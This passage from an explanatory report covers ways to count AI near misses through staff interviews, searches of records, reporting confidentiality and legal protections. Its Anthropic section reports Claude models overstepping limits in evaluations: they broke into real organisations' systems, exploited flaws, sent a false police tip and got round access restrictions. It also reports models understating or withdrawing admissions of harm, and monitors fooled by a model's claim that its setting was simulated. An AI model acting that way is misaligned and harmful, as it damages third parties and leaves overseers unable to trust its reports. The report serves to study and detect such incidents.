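The question should also cover only what the person could have seen. An employee can say that the model's output included a made-up ruling, but not why the model produced it.

Savage and colleagues' interviewees often described other people's near misses, presumably in part because that was safer than describing their own. Asking about colleagues can also show whether a problem is widespread. An opinion piece on Apolitical, a website for public servants, describes a July 2026 case in which two non-existent legal authorities appeared in submissions for the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor in England and Wales. The service said generative AI may have been the source. Someone caught the error before the main hearing, and the service then checked 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer.

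The article argues that this could show whether that lawyer had repeated the mistake, but not whether colleagues who worked the same way were making it too. Asking those colleagues would have been a start. However, what employees say about other people is second-hand, and three of them may all describe the same event. It is best to keep such accounts separate from the count until the person concerned has described the event, if they are willing to.

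### Fading memory, politeness and fatigue

NAOMS has unusually good data on forgetting. In a two-month test, interviewers asked some pilots about the past 30 days, some about the past 60 and some about the past 90. Per flight, the 60-day group recalled 27% fewer events than the 30-day group, and the 90-day group recalled 41% fewer. Tripling the period therefore raised the number of events per interview by only 77%. If events were equally common throughout, pilots recalled less than half as many from 31 to 60 days ago as from the past 30 days.

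The pilots were counting events such as bird strikes and hard landings. An employee will probably forget a wrong date in a draft much sooner than a pilot forgets one of those, perhaps within days. The interviewer also can't rely on people to know when they have forgotten something. More than 93% of the pilots said they were very or extremely confident in their counts.

People also misdate events. Someone asked about the past week may include a striking error from ten days ago. This inflates the figures for short periods more than for long ones, so some of the apparent forgetting in the NAOMS test may be misdating. Naming a boundary that people remember, such as Monday's staff meeting, should help. Regular interviews should also help, because the interviewer can check whether an event came up last time.

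The question "What did you have to fix?" assumes there was something to fix, so a helpful employee who had no near misses that week may mention a change of tone or a misplaced comma. The interviewer should say at the start that "nothing" is a good answer, and should ask what would have happened if the error had gone out, to screen out trivial corrections.

An employee who wants to please may play down errors to the manager who chose the AI tool and exaggerate them to a researcher who is plainly looking for them. In the English hospital, some patients worried about sounding negative even after the interviewers had assured them it wouldn't affect their care. According to the research that Connors and colleagues reviewed, people bend the truth to look respectable most on the telephone and least on a form they fill in alone. But forms sent by post typically get replies from only 10 to 20% of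 people, compared with about 60% for telephone surveys and 70% or more for surveys done in person.

Staff who tire of a question give the shortest acceptable answer, which for a near-miss question is "no". The Bern nurses filled in slips for a month, and NASA phoned each pilot at most once a year, so neither project shows how staff would answer a weekly question after forty weeks. An office could ask a different quarter of its staff each week, so that each person is asked once every four weeks.

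### Has anyone tried this with AI?

As of early December 2026, no organisation appears to have published how many AI near misses it found by asking its staff. The vendors' surveys did ask employees whether they had seen AI make mistakes, but the number of mistakes can't be worked out from the share of people who have ever seen one.

The closest published case is Assist, a generative AI tool that the UK government's communications service built for its own profession. *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (Government Communications, 2025) describes how the Assist team surveyed users, interviewed some of them individually and read random samples of anonymised prompts. Each team member looks after one category of risk. The team meets for 45 minutes every fortnight and asks whether anyone has anything to report from their own area or has noticed anything in another.

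The team sets aside regular time for this question, and inviting people to comment on each other's areas is a sensible way to catch what the responsible person has missed. But the question is put to the people who run the tool. The communicators who draft with it don't attend, although the team shares their feedback at the meeting. The toolkit describes how the team listed over 100 hypothetical risks and narrowed them to 33, but it doesn't give the number of errors that users caught.

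### An example: ten minutes about last week

The following interview is an untested illustration. The interviewer is not the employee's manager and has explained who will see the notes. The employee has their AI chat history open.

| Minutes | What the interviewer says | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'm interested in what the AI tools get wrong, not in checking your work. If nothing went wrong, that's useful too." | Makes "nothing" an easy answer |
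| 1 | "Since last Monday's meeting, what did you use AI for, and roughly how many times?" | Fixes the period and supplies a denominator |
| 2 | "What did you have to fix, redo or throw away?" | Brings out small corrections first |
| 3 | "Which of those would have mattered most if you'd missed it? Take me through what happened." | Gets one event in detail, including how the employee noticed |
| 1 | "Did you find a mistake in something that had already gone out? Did a tool do anything you hadn't asked for?" | Covers errors that nobody fixed in time, and AI agents |
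| 1 | "Have you heard of this happening to anyone else? No names, please." | Shows whether the problem is wider |
| 1 | "What day was that, and have you told anyone about it?" | Catches misdated events and duplicates |

Suppose the employee used AI for 12 letters and two summaries. They softened the tone of several letters, corrected a client's name in one and deleted an invented ruling from another. They choose the ruling as the most serious problem and explain that they looked it up only because its name seemed odd. Then they remember that a summary sent on Tuesday gave a filing deadline that was a week later than the real one. A colleague spotted the error on Thursday, days before the real deadline. They have also heard that someone else had trouble with an invented ruling.

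The interviewer records three near misses in 14 pieces of work: the name, the ruling and the deadline. Changes of tone don't count. The interviewer lists the story about the other employee separately, to check it against that person's own interview. The most useful detail may be that the employee checked the invented ruling because its name looked odd. This means the employee doesn't normally look rulings up, and would have sent the client one with a more plausible name.

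Interviewing all ten employees once a month in this way would take three hours and 20 minutes of paid time, counting both the interviewer's time and the employees'. Each interview covers only one week, so the interviews would cover six or seven of the 28 near misses that staff notice each month. If the employees described five, the manager could multiply by 4.3 and estimate that staff notice about 21 a month. With counts this small, the estimate could easily be off by half, so it would be better to add up three months of interviews before comparing AI tools.

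## Searching records and watching work

Nobody in the invented office notices 12 of the near misses that happen each month, many of them lucky near misses, so interviews can't reveal them. Someone has to watch people work or search their work records to find them.

### Observers in two intensive care units

*Reporting of unintended events in an intensive care unit* (Capuzzo, Nawfal and colleagues, 2005) compared staff reports with what observers saw at the University Hospital of Ferrara in Italy. For four weeks in late 2003, staff in two small intensive care units filled in a form whenever they came across an "unintended event", meaning anything that reduced or could have reduced a patient's margin of safety. Conditions for reporting were good, since the form listed common events, staff could leave off their names, and the director encouraged reports on ward rounds.

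On nine weekday mornings, a trainee doctor in each unit also watched the staff and filled in the same form. Staff thought the two observers were collecting data for a different study, a deception that raises ethical questions. The observers recorded 34 events. Staff reported 13 of these (38%) and no others.

The observers judged that staff had intercepted only three of the 34 events before they could affect the patient. Another 25 resolved themselves without harm or treatment, and six needed closer monitoring or a change in treatment. The published comparison of severity ratings implies that staff reported four of those six but only eight of the 25. Although the numbers are small, staff were much more likely to report an event that had made work for them than one that resolved itself.

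Eleven of the 34 events were alarms that somebody had switched off, six on ventilators and five on oxygen monitors. If the patient stays stable, a silent alarm has no visible effect, so there is nothing to put right. The form listed both kinds by name, so staff didn't have to work out whether they counted. Yet Capuzzo and colleagues write that staff were unaware of the problem and that only the observers' reports revealed it. They don't say how many of these alarms staff reported, but staff reported only two of the 13 airway and ventilator events. If staff and observers sorted events in the same way, at least four of the six ventilator alarms went unreported.

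A manager who had only the staff's forms might have tackled the wrong problems. Over the four weeks, 55% of staff reports concerned medication or tubes and catheters, compared with 24% of the events that observers recorded. Part of that gap arises because the staff's figure includes nights and weekends. On the mornings when observers were present, the staff's figure was 31%.

The observers spent about 126 hours on the wards, or just under four hours per event. Watching office staff use AI would probably find fewer events per hour. A doctor can see that an alarm is off, but an invented ruling seems real until somebody checks it, and an observer can't check everything. Searching the letters afterwards takes less work, if someone kept them.

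### How Anthropic found its own incidents

AI developers test their models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a simulated network. Each run produces a transcript of what the model wrote and did. In some of these tests, Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, knew the connection was open.

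Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the company began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The review covered 141,006 of Anthropic's own runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. None of the three organisations had detected the activity, so nobody could have reported it on a form or in an interview.

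The AI agents that the review relied on to find relevant transcripts missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed set. It had happened in January, before the other three.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person reviewing one transcript a minute would have needed about 153,000 hours, or some 85 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

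That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test a search well. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about the four before it ran the scan, so it could have adjusted the search until it found them.

The search for serious cases left room for milder ones. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four more kinds of behaviour, which the company considers significantly less severe:

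- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. In one, its model submitted a form to the Philadelphia police with a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic and the police each had a record of the tip for ten weeks without knowing what it was.

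Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Searches also turned up events closer to near misses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company ran automated monitors over recent internal tests. The monitors found several mistakes in how test environments were set up. Models had made use of these mistakes, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere. An engineer who saw only the test scores would have had no reason to report any of these mistakes.

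### Why nobody had found them sooner

The transcripts of the January incident existed for about seven months before anyone knew what was in them. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, so a random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

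Sampling works much better when the events are common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Someone who read five of the 43 runs, chosen at random, would have had a 71% chance of seeing at least one of the nine.

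Reading the right transcript doesn't help if the reader has no reason to be suspicious. Everyone involved believed that the connection was closed, so a web address in a transcript would have looked like part of the simulation. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic knew to check specifically whether any model had reached the real internet. A computer can search millions of transcripts for signs of that, but programming one to look for "anything that went wrong" is much harder.

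The same applies to an office. "Are our letters accurate?" is too vague to search for, but someone can check whether every ruling cited in the past six months exists. A search that specific misses other kinds of error, such as a letter that misdescribes a real ruling or gives the wrong filing deadline. Someone has to think of each of those errors and search for it separately.

Reviewers can also misjudge the flags that a search produces. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models learn. Human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than necessary.

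AI reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They missed the one that worried the company most, accepting the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. It is therefore safer to check what an AI system did as well as the explanation it gave.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few organisations could search on Anthropic's scale. Legal duties to report begin only once a company discovers an incident, so a company that never searches has less to explain to the authorities than one that searches thoroughly.

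### Estimating what both methods missed

Neither a search nor a round of interviews can reveal on its own how many events it missed. But if an office uses both, it can make an estimate from how much the two lists overlap:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ is the number of events on the first list, n₂ the number on the second, m the number on both, and N the estimated total.

Suppose interviews find 20 near misses in a quarter and a search of records finds 30, with six on both lists. The interviews picked up six of the 30 events in the records, or 20%. If they also picked up 20% of the events that the records missed, the 20 events from the interviews are 20% of the total, so the total is 100:

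20 × 30 / 6 = 100

Together, the two lists contain 44 different events, which leaves an estimated 56 that neither method found. The previous section's estimate of about 185 adverse events at the teaching hospital came from the same reasoning.

An estimate based on six matches is rough. One more match would lower it to 86, and one fewer would raise it to 120. Matching is also hard, because "it got a date wrong last week" could describe several of the errors in the records.

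The Ferrara study shows a more serious weakness. Staff reported 13 events, the observers recorded 34, and all 13 were on both lists:

13 × 34 / 13 = 34

The formula returns the length of the longer list whenever that list contains every event on the shorter one, so the estimate does not establish that the observers missed nothing. Capuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that both staff and observers may have concentrated on the events printed on the form and missed others. The observers may also have learned of some events from the staff, which would have increased the overlap between the lists.

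Applying the formula to Anthropic's searches gives a similar result. The first search found three serious incidents and the wide scan found four, including the same three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. Both searches looked for signs of internet access, so both could have missed an incident that left none.

The formula assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose there really are 100 near misses, but 50 of them are errors that no employee notices and no search recognises. Interviews find 40% of the other 50 (20 events), and the search finds 60% (30 events). If the methods are otherwise independent, they will have about 12 events in common:

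20 × 30 / 12 = 50

The lists are as long as in the first example, but the estimate is half the true number because it includes only the events that the two methods could have found.

The estimate can also be too high if each method tends to find what the other misses. The five methods tried with Dutch family doctors found 68 events, none of them by more than one method, so the formula would have required dividing by zero. An office comparing interviews with its sent letters would have the same problem. It would do better to use saved drafts and make a separate estimate for each kind of error.

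### When AI agents do the work

An AI agent's corrections usually stay in its transcript, as long as the system records every action, whereas an employee who deletes a false ruling may leave no trace. If an agent emails a letter and recalls it a minute later, the transcript shows both actions. A firm can search for recalled messages, restored files and repeated attempts at the same step, then check which followed an error that had already left the system.

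A search can also find an agent's mistakes that nobody corrected. The agent that opened the wrong folder and changed nothing gave staff nothing to fix, so they probably wouldn't mention it in an interview. Comparing the files it opened with the folder it was assigned would reveal the mistake, but the firm needs a written record of what the agent was allowed to do. The model that sent the false police tip had been told not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. A search for broken rules could have missed the tip.

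### Asking the model afterwards

Asking the AI system itself whether it did anything wrong would take much less work. In work published in December 2025, OpenAI tried to train a version of GPT-5 to answer this honestly. After its main answer, the model wrote a "confession" describing where it had failed to follow its instructions. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the main answer.

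In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is encouraging, but the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If, for example, it had misbehaved in a fifth of them, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. A model also can't confess to an error it doesn't recognise. If it treats an invented ruling as real, its confession won't mention the error, just as an employee who hadn't noticed the error wouldn't report it.

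Models without this training seem to be poor judges of themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of how they would behave in various situations with what they did. The two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04), and the models understated their harmful behaviour. When the researchers asked about AI assistants in general instead, most of the understatement disappeared and the correlation rose to 0.16, which is still weak. This resembles asking staff about their colleagues, but the answers seem to describe AI assistants in general rather than the particular model. The study also asked about situations in the abstract, whereas a model given the transcript of a finished task has much more evidence to judge from.

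When Anthropic investigated its incidents, researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, added a question from a human and recorded the model's answer. They mostly asked whether the systems were real and whether the model was causing harm, which is slightly different from asking whether it had broken its instructions.

Claude Mythos 5's answers depended heavily on when and how the researchers asked. Soon after it committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it carried out the plan, it almost never acknowledged one. When the researchers described a question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the rate rose from 13% to 27%. When the model conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time. Another model, by contrast, acknowledged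 its biased reasoning when questioned.

Despite these problems, Anthropic trusts such answers, along with a model's written reasoning, more than its other methods of investigation, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It also found that an open question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a specific question about the internet, so it makes sense to ask several times, in different words and at different points in the task, and to compare the answers with the transcript. If the model says it couldn't verify a ruling, that is a good reason for the office to look it up, but someone should look it up even if the model reports no problems.

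### What interviews and searches each find

| What the office wants to know about | Interview | Search of records |
|---|---|---|
| A false ruling that an employee deleted | Yes, if they remember it | Only if the firm kept the draft |
| A false ruling that nobody noticed in a sent letter | No | Yes, if the search checks rulings |
| An agent that opened the wrong folder | Only if someone happened to see it | Yes, if the system records which files it opened |
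| An error by a banned tool on a private phone | Possibly, if the employee trusts the interviewer | No |
| Why an employee caught an error | Usually | Rarely |
| How many errors there are per 100 letters | A rough estimate | Yes, for errors that the search can recognise |

A search can cover every letter, whereas the monthly interviews in the previous section covered only one week in four. It doesn't depend on memory, and the firm can repeat it in the same way after changing its AI model. If the search finds fewer invented rulings per 100 letters, the manager can be fairly confident that this isn't because staff have grown tired of reporting.

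Interviews are better at finding out why something happened, as they were at the English hospital with the new prescribing software. Even detailed records can leave the cause open to dispute. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September, it had concluded from the same transcripts and further experiments that the models' reasoning and recklessness were also at fault.

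Interviews and record searches work best in turn. In the example interview, the employee mentioned a summary that listed a filing deadline a week later than the real one. The firm could then compare every deadline in the past six months of summaries with the court's dates. Suppose this turns up nine wrong deadlines, and emails show that staff corrected four of them in time. The interviewer can ask the staff who caught those four what made them check, and the firm can warn anyone still relying on the other five.

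## Whose name stays on a report

The interviewer can ask staff how they caught a wrong deadline only if somebody recorded their names. But people who expect their name to appear on a report may decide not to file one. A firm therefore has to decide which names a report contains, who sees them and when to delete them.

Attribution means recording who or what was involved in an event. Suppose an employee reports that a colleague sent a summary with the wrong filing deadline, which the colleague got from the office's AI tool. The report could name the employee, the colleague, the tool and the tool's supplier.

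The tool's name is the most useful for removing the cause, because without it nobody knows which product to fix or stop using. With the reporter's name, the interviewer can ask what happened and the firm can give credit. The name of the colleague who relied on the AI mainly helps to find similar errors, as when the Crown Prosecution Service checked one lawyer's other cases, and a report can often omit it. But when people report an error in their own draft, the reporter is also the person who relied on the AI, so hiding one means hiding both.

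NASA removes people's names from the aviation safety reports it receives but keeps the aircraft model. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists a search NASA ran for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, on particular faults in the Boeing 737. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA doesn't verify what reporters write. An office that names suppliers in its log should add the same warning, since an entry shows only what one employee believed about a product.

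### Anonymous, confidential and de-identified reports

The people who receive an anonymous report don't know who wrote it. The recipient of a confidential report knows the author but tells nobody else. De-identification means removing the details that would reveal who is involved. Even an anonymous report may need it, because an unsigned note can still name a colleague or describe something only one person could have seen.

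Suppose the office receives a note saying "The AI got a date wrong." If the note is confidential, the person who keeps the log can ask which date, in what document and how the author noticed. If it is anonymous, no one can ask, and the note is nearly useless. *National Confidential Reporting Schemes*, an article about aviation, describes this inability to follow up as the main drawback of anonymous reporting, and adds that people could use such reports for purposes other than safety, such as settling a grudge. Names also help the firm to correct misunderstandings, recognise two reports of the same event and see how far the log depends on one person.

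Anonymity helps because the reporter doesn't have to trust anyone. An employee who used a banned tool may doubt that a colleague in human resources will keep the secret when a director asks. Staff in Bern reported far more errors on anonymous slips than through the hospital's ordinary system, although anonymity was only one of several differences between the two.

Software can restore some of the follow-up that anonymity prevents. A reporting website can give each anonymous reporter a random code, which they use to return later and answer questions. This works only if they come back, and someone who spent a minute describing a wrong date may not bother.

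### How NASA handles a pilot's name

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of this failure to share a near miss.

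The system opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying for it and NASA receiving the reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's briefing explain what happens to a report:

1. The reporter fills in a form on paper or online. An identification strip at the top holds their name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends a de-identified warning to an organisation that can act on it.
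3. The analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the reporter to clear up anything uncertain.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy.
5. Staff delete anything else that could identify the reporter or others named in the report.
6. The finished record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

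NASA keeps the report confidential while its analysts may still have questions, and makes it anonymous when they have finished. After that, NASA can't reveal the reporter's name even under pressure, but it also can't phone the reporter with further questions. The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

The analysts include pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, so they know what to ask. NASA doesn't allow them to have ongoing jobs with the FAA, airlines or similar organisations. An office could copy this by giving the reports to someone outside the reporter's chain of command, but that person would still need to understand the work.

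Confidentiality comes with limited immunity. Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude, reports it to NASA, and the FAA learns of it from radar. The FAA can't use the report against the pilot, but it can act on the radar data. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
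- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

If the FAA ever brings a case, the pilot can show the returned strip as proof of reporting, so NASA doesn't need to keep a record of who filed the report.

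The confidentiality and immunity protect people who report near misses, but don't cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes accident reports, with the reporter's name still on them, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. It sends reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The average was 11,000 a month in 2025, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025). By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports in total. Pilots sent 69% of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, flight attendants 15% and mechanics 3%.

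These numbers show that a confidential system can attract reports for 50 years. It's unclear how much confidentiality contributes, because pilots who report also gain protection from a fine or suspension.

Many airlines also run their own reporting programmes, which are closer to an office's log. NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, written in about 2002, warns that fear of liability can distort a company's own investigations, that staff may hold back, and that a company may suppress information that makes it look bad. NASA had an interest in arguing for its own system, but these weaknesses follow quite directly from having the employer receive the reports.

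### Why deleting names fails in a small office

A pilot is one of many thousands, but in an eight-person office, a report that reads "The person who runs payroll used the AI tool on Tuesday, and it entered the wrong tax code" identifies that person as clearly as a name would. It may also identify the reporter, if only one other person was at work on Tuesday. If one colleague files most of the reports, the others will probably guess that the same colleague filed this one.

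Three changes can make it harder to identify someone, but each removes information that the office could use.

| Remedy | How it would work here | What the office loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Release the report at the end of the quarter, without the day | Staff may rely on more wrong tax codes in the meantime, and nobody can connect the error to a software update |
| Pooling | Combine the report with those from nine similar offices | The office can't tell whether its own set-up caused the error |
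| Coarser categories | Write "An AI tool made an error in finance work" | Nobody knows to check tax codes |

If ten offices pool their reports, "the person who runs payroll" could be any of ten people. In European aviation, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) similarly lets small organisations share the work of collecting and analysing reports with others of the same kind.

Pooling reports makes it harder for strangers to identify the people involved, but colleagues may still recognise an incident because they were there. Less detailed data can also hide trends, as it did in NASA's survey of pilots.

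On Wednesday, the office could warn everyone to check any tax code that the AI tool supplies, and leave the account of what happened for the quarterly summary. But if only one person handles tax codes, even the warning points to them, and any wording vague enough to hide who was involved would be too vague to help.

Many AI tools record who used them and when, which adds another way to identify people. A manager who reads an anonymous report about an incident on Tuesday can look up who used the tool that day. The person who receives the reports should therefore not have access to the usage records, and anyone who does should see only summaries of the reports, without exact times.

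Reports about AI agents are even harder to de-identify. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain after an attack on an agent. The list includes the agent's memory, its messages and the systems it could reach. The experts warned that such reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting system.

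The same material would help explain an agent's own mistakes, such as opening the wrong folder. But it may include the employee's instructions and a client's private letters, and deleting a name from the top of the report doesn't remove it from the messages. A firm also can't always destroy the originals the way NASA does. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires organisations to keep some logs for at least six months.

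### Counting without identifying anyone

Sometimes a firm only needs to know how common a behaviour is. For example, it may want to know how many of its 50 employees used a banned AI tool last month, to decide whether to approve a better one. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, lets people answer honestly without revealing whether they used the tool.

Each employee draws one of ten cards. Seven cards read "I used a banned AI tool last month" and three read "I did not use a banned AI tool last month." The employee answers "yes" if the statement is true and "no" if it is false, then returns the card without showing it to anyone. A "yes" may come from someone who used a banned tool and drew the first statement, or from someone who didn't and drew the second.

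Let p be the proportion of cards with the first statement, and y the share of people who answer "yes". If s is the true share who used a banned tool, then on average

y = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − s)

Solving for s gives Warner's formula:

share = (y + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p = 0.7 and 23 of the 50 employees answer "yes", then y = 0.46 and the estimate is 0.16 / 0.4, or 40%. The formula fails when p = 0.5, because users and non-users would then be equally likely to answer "yes".

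A manager could still learn a little from an individual answer, but couldn't prove anything. If 40% of staff used a banned tool, a "yes" raises the probability that a particular employee did so from 40% to 61%, and a "no" lowers it to 22%.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(y(1 − y) / n) / (2p − 1)

where n is the number of people who answer. For 50 people, that is about 18 percentage points, compared with seven for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The usual 95% range would run from about 5% to 75%. The firm would need more than 320 people to make the randomised version as precise as 50 honest answers.

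The reason to use the cards is that people may lie when asked directly. If 40% used a banned tool but half of them deny it, a direct survey would show about 20%, no matter how many people were asked. With 50 employees, the cards typically give a more accurate estimate only if more than about four in ten users of the tool would lie to a direct question. With 500 employees, that threshold drops to about one in eight. Both comparisons assume that everyone follows the instructions on the cards, which a nervous employee may not do.

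The method is useless in the eight-person office. The standard error would be about 44 percentage points, and if two people answered "yes", the formula would estimate that −12.5% of staff had used a banned tool. Even in a large firm, the cards produce only a percentage. That can help the firm decide where to look, but it can't replace reports because it doesn't show what the tools got wrong.

### Lawsuits and safe harbours

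Companies avoid candid records partly because of discovery, in which each side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. As an example of the risk, McGregor notes that a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction in March 2026, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome.

McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. An engineer might then be told to "check every citation against a legal database" without hearing about the false ruling. This could reduce the legal risk, but the engineer would know less about why the check is needed, and other companies would learn nothing, much as other airlines learned nothing when United warned only its own pilots.

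A safe harbour, which limits how others can use a report against whoever made it, would address the fear more directly. Proposals like those of Shrishak and GovAI need to specify whose use of reports they would limit. The waiver for pilots covers only FAA penalties. A similar waiver for AI developers would leave a customer free to sue and demand the report in discovery, unless the law also restricted its use in court.

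Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a US database with mandatory reports of the most serious events and voluntary reports of near misses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that reports could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that a company that learned from incidents and made improvements would have evidence that it had acted reasonably.

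That is true of a company that fixed the flaw. But if a developer recorded in March that its model invented rulings, and was still selling it unchanged in September, the record would help the plaintiff. A safe harbour therefore matters most to companies that know about a flaw and haven't fixed it, which are also the companies the public has most reason to want held responsible.

### Protection under European aviation law

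European law goes further than the American waiver by also restraining employers. Under Regulation 376/2014, aviation staff must report certain safety events within 72 hours and can report others voluntarily. Each organisation must appoint people to handle the reports independently. Other staff may see names only when an investigation absolutely requires it, and the national databases hold no names.

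The European Union forbids employers to penalise staff who file a report or are mentioned in one because of what it contains. If offices had a similar rule, the employee who reported the wrong deadline wouldn't need to worry about getting the colleague into trouble. Subject to national criminal law, governments also may not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they know about only from a report. Staff can complain about breaches of these rules to a designated national body.

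The regulation withdraws protection in cases of wilful misconduct, or where someone showed serious disregard for an obvious risk and failed profoundly in their professional duty. This partly answers the objection that protection can shield negligence. The regulation deliberately still protects ordinary carelessness, because people might otherwise hide those mistakes. The regulator also loses little by promising not to punish a violation it would never have heard about without the report.

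Confidentiality can also shield the authorities that receive the reports, and rules about reckless pilots don't prevent this. In July 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 crashed in eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The Dutch broadcaster RTL later asked its government for reports on the safety of Ukrainian airspace before the crash. The responsible minister found two relevant reports and refused to release them, and a Dutch court upheld the refusal without reading either.

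The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice. In a non-binding opinion to the judges, Advocate General Collins (2023, *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws*) agreed that confidentiality is crucial to aviation reporting and that transparency cannot be the primary concern there. That may well be right for a pilot's account of a mistake, but it is less convincing as a reason to hide whether a government ignored a warning, since releasing a de-identified report need not expose its author. The regulation requires countries to publish yearly summaries and allows them to publish anonymised reports.

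Copying these protections for AI developers would be a bigger step. Aviation law mostly protects individuals who made an honest mistake, whereas a developer is a company that can postpone a repair because it costs too much. A safe harbour could therefore protect only prompt reports of near misses, and end if the company failed to fix the flaw by an agreed date. It shouldn't end merely because a company reports often. Pilots can lose their waiver because of an earlier FAA finding, but not because of earlier reports to NASA.

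### Anonymous channels inside AI companies

California's *SB 53* requires large developers of frontier models to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns to the company. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

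Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response, and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. The monthly updates address the lack of feedback that hospital staff often complain about. To update someone whose name it doesn't know, a company needs something like the random code described earlier, which would also let investigators ask that person questions.

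The channel is for serious warnings, so neither the false ruling nor the agent that opened the wrong folder would qualify. A developer could still invite its staff to report ordinary near misses through the same software. This might make the channel safer for people with serious concerns, because a manager who noticed that someone had used it would have little reason to suspect an accusation.

But a large company can contain teams as small as the eight-person office. If only four people ran the test that revealed a danger, a report describing the results must have come from one of them or someone they told. Directors who can decide the team's future may then read that description in the quarterly summary. Whoever writes the summary could leave out the name of the test and say only what kind of danger it revealed, as long as investigators can still see the full report.

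## What people agree to when they are asked

An employee may object to a report even if it leaves out their name. In the example interview, the employee described deleting an invented ruling from a letter. If a director mentions this at the next staff meeting, the employee could fairly complain that they had agreed only to a ten-minute chat.

### Four permissions

Someone who describes an error at work can agree to four separate things.

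| Permission | How the interviewer might ask for it |
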